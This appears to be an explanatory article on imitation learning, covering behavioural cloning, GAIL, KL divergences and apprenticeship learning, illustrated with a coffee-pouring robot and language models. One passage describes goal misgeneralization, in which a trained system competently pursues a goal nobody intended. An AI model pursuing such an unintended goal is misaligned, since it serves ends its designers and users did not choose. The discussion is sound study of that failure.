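# Which statistics of human behaviour an imitator is made to match, and why it matters

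## What a machine that copies people is given and how it is scored

Imitation learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system, the imitator, learns to act from records of a demonstrator's actions. The demonstrator might be a person steering a robot arm, a writer answering questions, or sometimes another machine. The imitator receives recordings of what the demonstrator did, but not the reasons for it. A training program adjusts the imitator until some summary of its behaviour comes close to the same summary of the recordings. Designers have to choose that summary. If the imitator stays in the setting where the recordings were made, the choice may hardly matter so long as the match is good. The harder problem is what the imitator does in situations that nobody recorded, and what goals its behaviour serves there.

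### Pouring coffee as a decision problem

The Miami Herald article *Silicon Valley's humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (2026) describes Encord, a San Francisco startup that sells movement data to companies that build household and factory robots. One of its operators, Fernando Flores, uses mechanical controllers to make robot arms pick up a coffee pot, pour into a mug and put the pot back. He then empties the mug by hand and repeats the task hundreds of times.

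Researchers usually describe a task like this as a Markov decision process, a model of a world that moves in steps. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) sets out the standard version. At each step the world is in some state, which here includes where the pot, the mug and the arms are, and how full the mug is. The robot takes an action, such as tilting the pot a little further, and the world moves to a new state. The probability of each new state depends on the old state and the action. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Running a policy from start to finish produces a sequence of states and actions called a trajectory.

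The reward function defines the robot's goal by giving states and actions a numerical score. Suppose it gives 10 points for a full mug and takes off 1 for each second and 20 for a spill. A clean six-second pour has a return (the total reward along the trajectory) of 4, and the same pour with a spill has a return of −16. Many versions also multiply later rewards by a discount factor below one, so that coffee now counts for more than coffee in an hour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the machine tries actions, receives these rewards and shifts its policy towards a higher expected return. A pure imitator receives no rewards and has only Flores's trajectories to learn from.

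### A language model is a policy too

The same scheme fits a language model, which produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The state is the prompt plus whatever the model has already written. The action is the next token, which is added to the text to form the new state. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the number of possible actions at 32,000 to 128,000, the size of the vocabulary. The model's output is already a policy, because it gives a probability for every possible next token given the text so far. A finished response is a trajectory, and its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, *Large Language Model Post-Training*, 2026).

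In the kitchen, coffee can splash unpredictably, whereas appending a token always has the same result, at least until a user replies or a software tool returns its output, adding text the model didn't write to the state. Another difference is that reward for generated text tends to come late. In the set-up that *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) formalises, every token receives a reward of zero except the last, which receives a score for the whole response. Some researchers therefore treat the entire response as one action in one state, the prompt. *CPGD* (2025) gives both this version and the token-by-token one. Treating the response as one action is simpler, but it leaves out the intermediate states, so it can't represent a model that goes wrong in its second sentence and has to carry on from there.

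*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) formally treats next-token prediction as a special case of imitation learning. Roboticists have in turn adopted next-token prediction. *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes a household robot from the company Physical Intelligence. The first stage of training turns instructions, camera images and arm movements into tokens and trains the model to predict the next one.

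### What the recordings leave out

A demonstration records what the demonstrator did in the states that came up, and sometimes only part of that. Hadid (2026) reports in *To train robots, AI companies are paying people in India* that AI companies pay people across India to film themselves doing household chores. But the video does not capture the torque, force and grip that a robot hand needs, so firms like Encord have operators control the robot itself.

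Even a perfect record of movement omits the reason for it. Flores's data does not specify whether the goal is a full mug, a dry counter, a satisfied customer or a smooth arc of the wrist. It also omits what he would have done in other situations, such as if the mug had been upside down or a child's hand had been resting on it. Operators also edit the record. When Flores spills, he deletes the attempt because, as he told the Miami Herald, "Typically, we don't want any mistakes". This is sensible if the aim is clean pouring, but it leaves the robot with data on hundreds of good pours and little or nothing on what a person does about coffee on the counter.

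Intent means the goal or values behind the demonstrations, which the demonstrator would want pursued in new situations too. Flores intends to get coffee into the mug and presumably not to scald anyone, although his data may not include any pour that risked it. People often confuse whether an imitator performs as well as the demonstrator in the same setting with whether it pursues the same ends in a different one. A robot could match Flores's performance at Encord's counter and still pour coffee over a child's hand in somebody's home.

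The question about performance is the easier one to answer, though it is harder than it looks. Counting the states in which imitator and demonstrator choose the same action is a poor test, since a single wrong action, such as tilting the pot before it is over the mug, can ruin the task. Arora and Doshi recommend comparing the two policies' returns under the demonstrator's true reward function, which penalises serious mistakes but not harmless differences. This requires knowing the true reward function. That is trivial in a simulation, but with real people, finding the function is nearly the whole problem.

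### Three summaries

The action distribution is the probability that the demonstrator takes each action in a given state. The visitation distribution is how often each state, or each state-action pair, occurs when a policy runs. A feature average is the expected value of a chosen measurable property of the behaviour, such as how full a mug ends up.

Different imitation methods match different statistics. Behavioural cloning matches actions through supervised training. Adversarial imitation matches visits, using a classifier trained to distinguish the imitator from the demonstrator. Much of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour, matches feature averages.

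*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal, 2026) describes three things a language model can be made to match: next-token probabilities, how often each pairing of a text-so-far with a next token occurs, or a few features of each response. The paper's own system uses eight numbers per response, covering helpfulness, harmlessness, topic and length, so two responses with the same eight numbers count as the same even if they differ in other ways.

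### Two ways to measure a mismatch

Once the designer has chosen a summary, they need a measure of how far the imitator's version is from the demonstrator's. The most common is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For distributions q and p, it is the sum over outcomes of q × log(q/p). This is how much more probable q makes an outcome than p does, on a logarithmic scale, averaged over the outcomes q produces. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, and it is not symmetric. The forward KL takes q as the demonstrator and p as the imitator, so it averages over what the demonstrator does. The reverse KL swaps them and averages over what the imitator does.

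Suppose a vase stands in front of the mug, and the arm can reach round it to the left or to the right. An imitator can go wrong by neglecting a route that the demonstrator uses or by taking up a route that the demonstrator avoids. With natural logarithms the costs are these:

| Left/right probabilities | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator 50/50, imitator 99/1 (neglects a route) | 1.61 | 0.64 |
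| Demonstrator 99/1, imitator 50/50 (takes up a rare route) | 0.64 | 1.61 |

Forward KL is harsh on omission and reverse KL is harsh on invention. At the extremes the gap has no limit. If the imitator never goes right while the demonstrator does so half the time, the forward KL is infinite and the reverse KL is only 0.69. (*TMPO* (2026) describes such a collapse as free of penalty under reverse KL. Strictly, the term for the abandoned route is zero; the 0.69 comes from the extra weight on the other route.)

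With only two outcomes, a flexible imitator can copy the 50/50 split exactly, and both forward and reverse KL fall to zero. The direction matters when the match is imperfect, as it nearly always is in practice. Under forward KL, an imitator too simple to represent two separate routes will spread its probability to cover both, and may put much of it on the path between them, where the vase is. *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (2019) reports that in small simulated tasks, training on forward KL led to unsafe blends of the demonstrator's alternatives, while training on reverse KL led the imitator to settle on one of them. Forward KL is usually called mode-covering and reverse KL mode-seeking, where a mode is a peak of the distribution.

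These are tendencies and don't always hold. According to *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026), which studies training one language model to imitate another, reverse KL favours a single peak less as the demonstrator's distribution flattens, and in the limit it is equivalent to forward KL. That makes sense, since a flat distribution has no peak.

Most imitators are trained to minimise forward KL, whether or not anyone chose it for its properties. Supervised fine-tuning, the standard way to teach a language model from example answers, raises the probability of the recorded answers by minimising the average of −log p over the demonstrator's outputs. As Wiliński and colleagues note, that average equals the forward KL plus a term that depends only on the demonstrator, so lowering the average lowers the forward KL. This method needs only samples of the demonstrator's outputs. *Aligning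 Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) points out that reverse KL needs fresh outputs from the imitator. It also needs an estimate of how probable the demonstrator would have made each of those outputs, which another language model can supply directly but a person like Flores cannot.

### When the situations change

Distribution shift is a systematic difference between the situations in the training data and those the system encounters in use. Some of it comes from a change in surroundings, as when the robot moves from Encord's mock-up of an American home to a real one with different cupboards. To counter this, Flores moves the mug and changes the objects around the coffee maker, so that the recordings cover more states.

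The imitator can also cause the shift itself. A robot that spills then faces a wet counter, which is the state that Flores deleted. Similarly, a language model trained on people's writing learns to continue their sentences, but in use it continues its own. Zhao and colleagues observe that this kind of training may never directly correct errors that arise only in use. One remedy is to let the model write first and then score what it wrote.

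Systems can cope with conditions that differ a good deal from those they were trained in. The robot of Black and colleagues cleaned kitchens and bedrooms in homes absent from its training data, in runs of 10 to 15 minutes. Only a small part of that data, about 400 hours, was recorded by mobile robots in other homes. In the first phase of training, 97.6% of the examples came from other sources, including other kinds of robot and the web. This is strong evidence that skill can carry over to new places, but much weaker evidence about goals. The experimenters supplied the goals as instructions (put the dishes in the sink), and a robot that had picked up the wrong ones would have few occasions to show it while tidying a kitchen.

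*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) distinguishes the two ways a system can fail in a new setting. In capability misgeneralization, the system acts incompetently. In goal misgeneralization, it competently pursues a goal that nobody intended. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an agent that still avoids every obstacle on its way to the wrong place. The two failures need different remedies, because a better grasp of physics would fix a clumsy system but would make a system with the wrong goal more effective at pursuing it.

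The idea arose in reinforcement learning. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) extends it to any learning method and adds the condition that the system must be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting. In one of its examples, the designers intended an agent to navigate to rewarding points. The agent instead learned the goal of imitating a demonstration, so it does well only while it has a good demonstrator to copy.

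The two failures are hard to tell apart from the outside. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) notes that a wrong goal often leads to a failure of capability too, and that no one could yet show conclusively that the reported cases involve a wrongly learned goal. If the robot pours over the child's hand, it may have been following the motion of pouring, or it may not have recognised the hand.

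### What different kinds of evidence can show

Given assumptions about the data and the learner, proofs can bound how much return an imitator loses in the environment where the demonstrations took place. They can also show that some facts about a demonstrator's values cannot be recovered from any amount of behaviour. But they cannot determine which goal a particular trained network will pursue.

Experiments in simulated worlds come closer to that. The experimenter writes the true reward function, alters the world and checks whether the imitator still earns the reward, so both questions have measurable answers. But the worlds are small, and their goals are crude compared with what people want.

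Language-model experiments use the kind of systems that people deploy, but their results are harder to measure cleanly because nobody has the true reward function for a good answer. Researchers rely instead on human or automated judges, or on probes of what the model favours on topics far from its training examples. Conceptual arguments can cover imitators far more capable than any that researchers have tested. Their conclusions depend on premises about how such a system would generalise, and the people making the arguments disagree mostly about those premises.

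## Methods that match actions and methods that match visits

Behavioural cloning trains the imitator to predict the action that the demonstrator took in each recorded state. The imitator doesn't act in the world at all during training. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, describe a basic version that counts the states in which the imitator's action differs from the recorded one. A more common choice in practice is the log loss, which supervised fine-tuning also uses:

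loss(π) = −Σ log π(a | s), summed over every recorded pair of state s and action a

Suppose Flores tilted the pot in a certain state. That pair of state and action adds 0.22 to the loss if the imitator gives tilting a probability of 0.8 there, and 2.30 if it gives 0.1.

Although the log loss is computed one step at a time, lowering it always raises the probability of the complete recordings. This is because a trajectory's probability is the product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities, and the environment's part is the same for every policy. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, treat cloning as maximum-likelihood estimation of the demonstrator's trajectories. *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* describes the same objective as minimizing the forward KL divergence between the demonstrator's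 and the imitator's distributions of trajectories.

Even so, cloning compares the two policies only in states that the demonstrator visited. *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu, 2019) expresses cloning's objective as the forward KL between the demonstrator's and the imitator's action probabilities, averaged over the demonstrator's states. Flores deleted his spills from the recordings, so none of them shows a wet counter, and the imitator's loss is the same whether it would wipe up a spill or keep pouring.

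### Counting where a policy goes

The visitation distribution covers states as well as actions. For a policy π and a discount factor γ, it is:

ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ) × π(a | s) × Σ γᵗ P(sₜ = s), summed over steps t = 0, 1, 2, …

Here P(sₜ = s) is the probability that a run of the policy is in state s at step t. The sum counts visits to s, with later visits weighted slightly less, and the factor 1 − γ scales the weighted counts so that they add up to one. The expected return is the sum of ρ(s, a) × r(s, a) over all pairs, divided by 1 − γ. Two policies with the same visits therefore have the same expected return under every reward function that scores states and actions, even one that nobody has written down, which is the main reason to match visits.

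A small example shows how much the two summaries can differ. Suppose the counter starts dry and Flores always pours slowly, which keeps it dry. The imitator pours slowly 99 times in 100 and hastily once, and a hasty pour leaves the counter wet for the rest of the run. At the dry counter, the forward KL between the two sets of action probabilities is only 0.01. But with γ = 0.99, half of the imitator's visits are at a wet counter, where Flores has none, and the forward KL between the two visitation distributions is 0.70.

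### How GAIL works

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, introduced a method for matching visits, usually called GAIL. They took the idea from generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network produces images and another learns to tell them from real ones. GAIL repeats four steps:

1. Run the current imitator in the environment and record its state-action pairs.
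2. Train the discriminator a little further on telling these pairs from the demonstrator's. Its output, D(s, a), is the estimated probability that a pair came from the imitator.
3. Use −log D(s, a) as the reward, and take one step of reinforcement learning towards a policy with a higher expected total. Ho and Ermon's training method limits how far the policy can move in one step, because the estimates are noisy.
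4. Return to the first step with the new policy. Its visits have changed, so the discriminator needs further training.

(Ho and Ermon call log D a cost to minimise, which comes to the same thing. Many later papers swap the labels and let D be the probability that a pair came from the demonstrator.)

In the coffee example, the best possible discriminator would divide the imitator's share of visits to each pair by the sum of the imitator's and demonstrator's shares. For a slow pour at a dry counter, this gives D = 0.33 and a reward of 1.10. Flores never pours hastily and never has a wet counter, so D is 1 and the reward is zero for any pair that includes either. An imitator that pours hastily therefore loses the reward at that step and at every later one. The log loss, by contrast, reflects only the one percentage point missing from the slow pour.

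If GAIL's training succeeds completely, the imitator's visits match the demonstrator's and the discriminator outputs ½ for everything. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) points out that the discriminator is then uninformative. Ni, Sikchi and colleagues (2020), in *f-IRL*, note that the final reward can't be used to train a new policy from scratch. GAIL therefore produces a policy but doesn't recover a reward that describes the policy's goal.

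Cloning needs only the recordings, whereas GAIL also has to let a half-trained imitator act, over and over. Ho and Ermon report that GAIL took about as many interactions with the simulator as ordinary reinforcement learning had needed to train the demonstrators on the true reward. On a real robot, the imitator would make many physical mistakes during this training.

In a large environment, a few hundred demonstrations cover a tiny fraction of the possible state-action pairs. Ho and Ermon note that an imitator that matched such a sample exactly could never enter a pair missing from it. A neural-network discriminator avoids this by treating similar pairs alike, so in practice GAIL matches visits only as finely as its discriminator distinguishes them. If the discriminator gives the same output for a full mug and a nearly full one, the imitator won't learn that difference from it.

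### Which method minimises which divergence

Ghasemipour and colleagues describe each of the main imitation methods as minimising some divergence between demonstrator and imitator. Their list includes the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which Ho and Ermon compute by summing each distribution's KL divergence from the average of the two. The list also includes f-divergences, a family that contains Jensen-Shannon and both directions of KL.

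| Method | What it compares | Divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | Actions, in the demonstrator's states | Forward KL |
| DAgger | Actions, in states pooled from the policies run so far | Forward KL |
| GAIL | State-action visits | Jensen-Shannon, with a bonus for varied actions |
| General form of GAIL | State-action visits | Any symmetric f-divergence, with the same bonus |
| AIRL | State-action visits | Reverse KL (disputed) |
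| FAIRL | State-action visits | Forward KL |
| f-MAX | State-action visits | Any f-divergence; forward KL needs FAIRL's different reward |

In DAgger, the demonstrator says what they would have done in states that the imitator reached, so the demonstrator must still be available. AIRL is related to GAIL, but its discriminator is designed to yield a reward function. Ghasemipour and colleagues introduced FAIRL and f-MAX.

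For the flooded counter, the measured difference between the imitator's visits and Flores's depends heavily on the choice of divergence. The forward KL is 0.70, the Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.43, and the reverse KL is infinite because the imitator goes where Flores never does.

Ghasemipour and colleagues devised FAIRL to separate two possible reasons why cloning and the adversarial methods perform differently. Cloning ignores where the imitator goes, and it uses forward KL, while AIRL and GAIL use other divergences. FAIRL keeps the forward KL but applies it to visits instead of actions, so if it does better than cloning, the direction of the divergence can't be the reason. The forward KL over visits is exactly the forward KL over states plus the quantity that cloning minimises. In the coffee example, 0.69 of the 0.70 comes from the states and 0.01 from the actions.

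Some of the table's entries are open to argument. Ni and colleagues deny that AIRL minimises reverse KL. Ghasemipour and colleagues' derivation assumes an unrestricted discriminator, but the published AIRL builds the policy's own action probabilities into its discriminator, and Ni and colleagues show that the derivation then fails. They seem to be right about AIRL as published, and the table's entry fits a simplified version. *Learning from Observation* (Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes GAIL as minimising reverse KL, although Ho and Ermon's objective is Jensen-Shannon.

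Researchers also disagree somewhat about how GAIL's divergence, Jensen-Shannon, behaves. Ghasemipour and colleagues describe it as more mode-seeking than cloning's, while *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* calls both mode-covering. Both descriptions are defensible, since Jensen-Shannon lies between the two directions of KL.

### When nobody recorded the actions

The chore videos from India show where a hand goes but not how hard it grips. Behavioural cloning can't use them on their own, because they contain no recorded actions for it to predict.

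The robot can sometimes reconstruct the actions. *Feasibility-aware Imitation Learning from Observation with Multimodal Feedback* (2026) describes the standard procedure, behavioural cloning from observation. The robot first moves about and records its own states and actions. From these it learns an inverse dynamics model, which estimates the action taken between one state and the next. The model then labels the demonstrations with estimated actions, and cloning proceeds as usual. However, several actions may lead to the same next state. *Imitation Learning from Observations by Minimizing Inverse Dynamics Disagreement* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2019) explains that the estimate then depends on which of those actions the robot happened to take more often while collecting data.

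The alternative is to train the imitator without comparing actions. In *Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation*, Torabi, Warnell and Stone (2018) altered GAIL so that the discriminator receives a state and the next state. They wanted the imitator to have the same effect on its surroundings as the demonstrator, even if its actions differ. *State-only Imitation with Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (2020) notes that AIRL can't be altered this way because its discriminator requires the action.

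Torabi and colleagues warn that matching single states may fail on cyclic tasks. For example, stirring coffee clockwise and anticlockwise puts the spoon in the same places equally often, so a discriminator given only the spoon's position can't distinguish the two. Two successive positions show the direction of stirring, so comparing pairs of states solves the problem.

Successive states may still not show which action was taken. Yang and colleagues proved that when imitator and demonstrator have the same body and surroundings, the reverse KL over state-action visits equals the reverse KL over pairs of successive states plus a term for disagreement about which action caused each change. That term is zero if only one action could have caused each change. A robot hand doesn't meet this condition, since many combinations of joint forces produce the same movement. A robot trained on video might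 move the pot exactly as the person did while squeezing the handle three times as hard. The condition does hold for a language model, since a transcript of the tokens shows every action.

Sometimes the actions are available but useless, because the demonstrator's body differs from the imitator's. Burnwal and colleagues give the example of a robot with a low speed limit that has to imitate a fast one. The slow robot can't reproduce the fast one's actions or its changes of state from one step to the next, but it can visit similar states in similar proportions. Some methods therefore go back to matching single states when the physics differs. *Experience-Based Feasibility-Aware Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation under Embodiment Mismatch* (2026) still matches successive states, but it uses the robot's own experience to estimate which of the demonstrator's transitions the robot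 could make, and gives less weight to the rest.

State matching doesn't require a demonstrator. Ni and colleagues observe that a designer may find it easier to specify the desired states directly, for instance by ruling out unsafe ones. Ghasemipour and colleagues trained a simulated arm on a pushing task using only lines and points that a short script had placed in space. The arm performed far worse than one trained by reinforcement learning with the proper reward function.

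### Each pattern of visits fits one policy

If the record includes actions and the environment stays fixed, matching actions perfectly is equivalent to matching visits perfectly.

If the imitator starts in the same states as Flores, with the same probabilities, and has his action probabilities in every state he visits, then each next state is as probable for the imitator as for Flores. The same holds at every later step, so the imitator reaches only states that Flores visits, and visits each with the same probability as he does.

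To get from visits to actions, divide:

π(a | s) = ρ(s, a) / Σ ρ(s, a′), summed over all actions a′ in state s

If tilting the pot over a half-full mug makes up 3% of all visits and holding it still over a half-full mug makes up 1%, the policy tilts with probability 0.75 in that state. No other probability would produce those percentages. Ho and Ermon state the result as a one-to-one correspondence between policies and visitation distributions. The correspondence holds only for states the policy visits. In other states the formula divides zero by zero, so Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman (2022), in *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures*, describe the policy as unique except on states with no visits.

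Ghasemipour and colleagues conclude that cloning and the adversarial methods both recover the demonstrator's policy at their optimum. A perfect match of visits therefore contains no more information about what the demonstrator wanted than a perfect match of actions. If GAIL captures intent better than cloning, the advantage must come from something other than a perfect match.

The correspondence also assumes that the policy depends only on the current state, but people also act on what they remember. Suppose a person always fills three mugs and then stops, and the state doesn't include the number already filled. Laroche and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, every policy with memory has a memoryless counterpart with identical visits. In this example, the counterpart fills another mug with probability ¾ and stops with probability ¼ at each step. It fills three mugs on average,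 so it earns the same expected return under any reward for single steps. But it fills exactly three on only about 11% of runs, and none on a quarter of them. Adding the number of filled mugs to the state would remove the difference.

### Where the methods part

No trained imitator matches perfectly. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) list the usual causes in *Of Moments and Matching*: a policy class that is too restricted, training that stops short of the optimum, and poor estimates from limited demonstrations. When matching is imperfect, the two kinds of method can rank the same imitators differently.

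Compare the robot that floods the counter with a tidier one that uses an unusual grip on 10% of its pours, which makes no difference to anything afterwards. Their scores, in forward KL, are:

| Imitator | Mismatch in actions | Mismatch in visits |
|---|---|---|
| Pours hastily 1% of the time and floods the counter | 0.01 | 0.70 |
| Uses an unusual grip 10% of the time, with no further effect | 0.11 | 0.11 |

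Cloning gives a better score to the robot that floods the counter, while visit matching gives a better score to the one with the odd grip. Most people would choose the robot with the odd grip. Swamy and colleagues explain that, in general, comparing visits can show where the imitator's actions lead, which comparing action probabilities can't.

However, visit matching does not measure what matters to people. It would count a harmless change of route around the kitchen as a large mismatch if the new route passed through many states Flores never entered.

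If the imitator cannot represent the demonstrator's policy, the disagreement between the two kinds of method persists however much data there is. Foster and colleagues' main guarantees for cloning assume realizability, which means that the imitator can represent that policy. Sriraman and colleagues mention two common ways for this assumption to fail. A human demonstrator may have senses that the robot lacks, and a small language model may be too simple to copy a large one. Such an imitator must make errors somewhere. Cloning tends to put them in states that the demonstrator seldom visited, even if a mistake there ruins the rest of the run. Visit matching puts them where they least affect the imitator's path.

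Neither method separates what the demonstrator meant to do from what they did. Sriraman and colleagues model a demonstrator who usually follows a good policy but sometimes slips. An imitator that perfectly matches the recorded actions or visits will reproduce the slips too.

Cloning gives no training signal about states that the demonstrator never visited. GAIL gives one about those that the imitator reaches during training, because the discriminator learns that Flores is never there. The wet counter earns no reward, so the imitator learns to avoid it and, if it can, to get back to a dry one. This is useful, but it doesn't teach the imitator what Flores would do about a spill. GAIL will favour sweeping the coffee onto the floor if that dries the counter fastest and the state doesn't include the floor.

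Some situations, like the child's hand on the mug, may never arise in the training environment. Then neither method provides any signal, and what the imitator does depends on how its network generalises from what it learned in other situations.

### An imitator with values that nobody holds

Suppose half of a population is strict about both privacy and honesty, and the other half is lenient about both. An imitator answers questions on the two subjects in separate conversations, and it draws each answer independently, strict or lenient with equal probability. On either question alone it matches the population perfectly. The pairs of answers look quite different:

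| Privacy | Honesty | People | Imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Strict | 50% | 25% |
| Lenient | Lenient | 50% | 25% |
| Strict | Lenient | 0% | 25% |
| Lenient | Strict | 0% | 25% |

Half of the time the imitator gives a mixed pair, which no person does. This can lead it to act in ways that everyone in the population would reject. For example, if an employer asks about an employee's illness, a strict person declines to discuss it, and a lenient one might tell a kind lie. An imitator that is strict about honesty and lenient about privacy gives the employer a full and accurate account.

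Neither summary in this section would reveal the problem. The state is just the question, so the action distribution is 50/50 in both states for both people and the imitator. The visits also match, with each of the four question-answer pairs making up a quarter of the total. A GAIL discriminator that saw one answer at a time could do no better than chance. As with the three mugs, the cause is that a person answers both questions with the same outlook, but the state doesn't include that outlook.

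The mismatch would show up in the joint distribution of the same person's answers, which is the distribution over whole trajectories if a trajectory consists of one person's answers. The forward KL for this joint distribution is 0.69 here, although it is zero for each question separately. The mismatch would also show up in a single feature average, such as the proportion of people whose two answers agree, which is 100% for the real people and 50% for the imitator.

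Ordinary cloning learns the connection if both questions come up in one conversation, because the state at the second question then includes the first answer. In the recordings, a strict answer always follows a strict one, so an imitator that kept answering at random would incur an avoidable loss of 0.69 on each answer to the second question.

When conversations are separate, someone must have recorded who said what. If the data are anonymous single answers, they are equally consistent with a population in which half the people hold mixed views, and no method of imitation can tell the two populations apart.

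Linked data help, but the full joint distribution soon becomes too large to estimate. Twenty questions with two possible answers each allow more than a million combinations. *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* gives this kind of exponential growth as its reason for comparing state-action pairs instead of whole trajectories. Agreement between pairs of answers requires only 190 averages for twenty questions, but it can miss patterns that appear only among three or more answers.

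## Methods that match feature averages and infer a reward

The visitation distribution of even a small environment contains thousands of numbers, most of them unimportant. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) instead matches the averages of a short list of features. Its main example is highway driving. A competent driver keeps a safe distance, prefers some lanes and maintains a reasonable speed, but could hardly say how many metres of distance are worth one lane change. Abbeel and Ng could drive, but they did not believe they could write down a reward function that captured these trade-offs. They proposed that the designer list the features that matter and that an algorithm infer the weight of each from demonstrations.

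Each item on the list is a feature, φ, which gives every state a number between 0 and 1. For example, a feature might be 1 when the car is in the right lane and 0 otherwise. The method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of the features:

R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s)

The designer knows the features but not the weights. The average of feature i under a policy π is its expected discounted total over a run:

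μᵢ(π) = E[Σ γᵗ φᵢ(sₜ)]

The expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, so the expected return is:

E[Σ γᵗ R(sₜ)] = w₁μ₁(π) + w₂μ₂(π) + … + wₖμₖ(π)

When the reward is a weighted sum of features, a policy affects the expected return only through its feature averages. An imitator that matches the demonstrator's averages therefore gets the same expected return whatever the weights are, so there is no need to find them. If the match is approximate, with no average off by more than ε, and the absolute values of the weights sum to at most 1, the expected returns differ by at most ε.

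Matching how often the human takes each action in each state gives a similar guarantee for every reward function on states and actions. Matching feature averages involves far fewer numbers, but the guarantee covers only rewards built from the listed features.

### How apprenticeship learning works

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm has four steps:

1. Start with any policy and measure its feature averages.
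2. Find the weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. Stop if that margin is smaller than a chosen tolerance.
4. Otherwise, use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, measure its averages and go back to step 2.

This produces a collection of policies. A person can inspect them and pick one, or a program can mix them by drawing one at random at the start of each run, with probabilities that bring the feature averages as close as possible to the demonstrator's.

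In Abbeel and Ng's driving experiment, one of them drove a simulated car in five styles for two minutes each, and their algorithm imitated all five recognisably. Two styles had the same collision average, 0.06. In one, the driver stayed off the road on the right and came back onto it to hit cars. In the other, the driver kept to the middle lane and ignored whatever was in it. The algorithm gave collisions a weight of 0.108 for the first style and 0.009 for the second, and it gave the middle lane a weight of 0.81 for the second. The weights therefore separated a driver who wanted to crash from one who didn't care. This is encouraging, but Abbeel and Ng's theory guarantees only the return, not the weights. They also picked the final policies by inspection.

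### A driver who always goes at 50

Suppose the demonstrator always drives at 50 km/h and the designer's only feature is speed. An imitator that stands still half the time and drives at 100 km/h the other half matches the average speed.

| | Demonstrator | Imitator |
|---|---|---|
| Average speed | 50 | 50 |
| Average squared speed | 2,500 | 5,000 |
| Reward per step, if reward is speed | 50 | 50 |
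| Reward per step, if reward is −(speed − 50)² | 0 | −2,500 |

The imitator loses no reward if reward is linear in speed, but it loses 2,500 at every step if reward is minus the squared difference between its speed and 50.

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm would produce this imitator if the car could go at any speed from 0 to 100. Suppose the first policy is to stand still. The demonstrator is faster, so step 2 gives speed a positive weight, and the best policy for a positive weight is to go at 100. No weight now gives the demonstrator a higher reward than both policies, so the search stops and the program mixes the two policies in equal parts.

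The example also shows why step 2 has to consider all the earlier policies. If it considered only the latest, the weight would turn negative after the policy of going at 100, the next policy would be to stand still, and the two would alternate forever. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* discusses this kind of loop. It describes the method as a game in which an imitator has to fool a classifier, which is also how GAIL works.

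Abbeel and Ng allow for rewards that a weighted sum of the features doesn't quite capture, and show that the imitator's loss grows in proportion to the largest error of the best such sum. This is reassuring only when that error is small. Here the best straight line differs from the true reward by up to 1,250, and the imitator loses twice that.

Adding squared speed as a feature removes the loophole, because −(speed − 50)² equals −speed² + 100 × speed − 2,500, which is a weighted sum of the two features plus a constant. An imitator that matches both averages has a speed variance of 2,500 − 50² = 0, so it always drives at 50. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, give the general result that matching the averages of all squares and products guarantees equal performance under any quadratic cost.

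Two averages are enough here only because the demonstrator never varies. A driver who goes at 40 half the time and 60 half the time has an average speed of 50 and an average squared speed of 2,600. An imitator that goes at 50 for 96% of the time, stands still for 2% and goes at 100 for 2% has the same two averages. But if the police fine anyone going above 80, the imitator can be fined for its speed, while the driver never goes fast enough.

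### Doing better than the demonstrator

An imitator that matches a bad driver's averages drives just as badly. Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (2007), removed this upper limit by using one more piece of knowledge, the sign of each weight. They define every feature so that more of it is better (avoiding collisions, say, instead of having them). No weight is then negative, and they scale the weights to add up to 1. The learner chooses a mixture of policies ψ, and an imaginary opponent chooses the weights that make the learner look worst beside the demonstrator:

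v* = max over ψ of min over w of Σ wᵢ(μᵢ(ψ) − μᵢ(demonstrator))

The value v* can't be negative. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, it would be the same if the opponent chose the weights first, and the learner could then respond with the best policy for those weights, which is at least as good as the demonstrator's. If some mixture has a higher average than the demonstrator on every feature, v* is positive and the learner does better whatever the true weights are.

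Syed and Schapire tested this in a driving simulation with features for speed, collisions and leaving the road. One demonstrator drove fast and was indifferent to collisions, with 1.1 collisions a second. Syed and Schapire's method drove just as fast but had 0.5 a second. Another demonstrator drove slowly and tried to crash, hitting other cars 2.23 times a second. Abbeel and Ng's method reproduced that rate exactly, while Syed and Schapire's drove at medium speed and hit nothing. With no demonstrations, Syed and Schapire's method drove at the same medium speed and again hit nothing.

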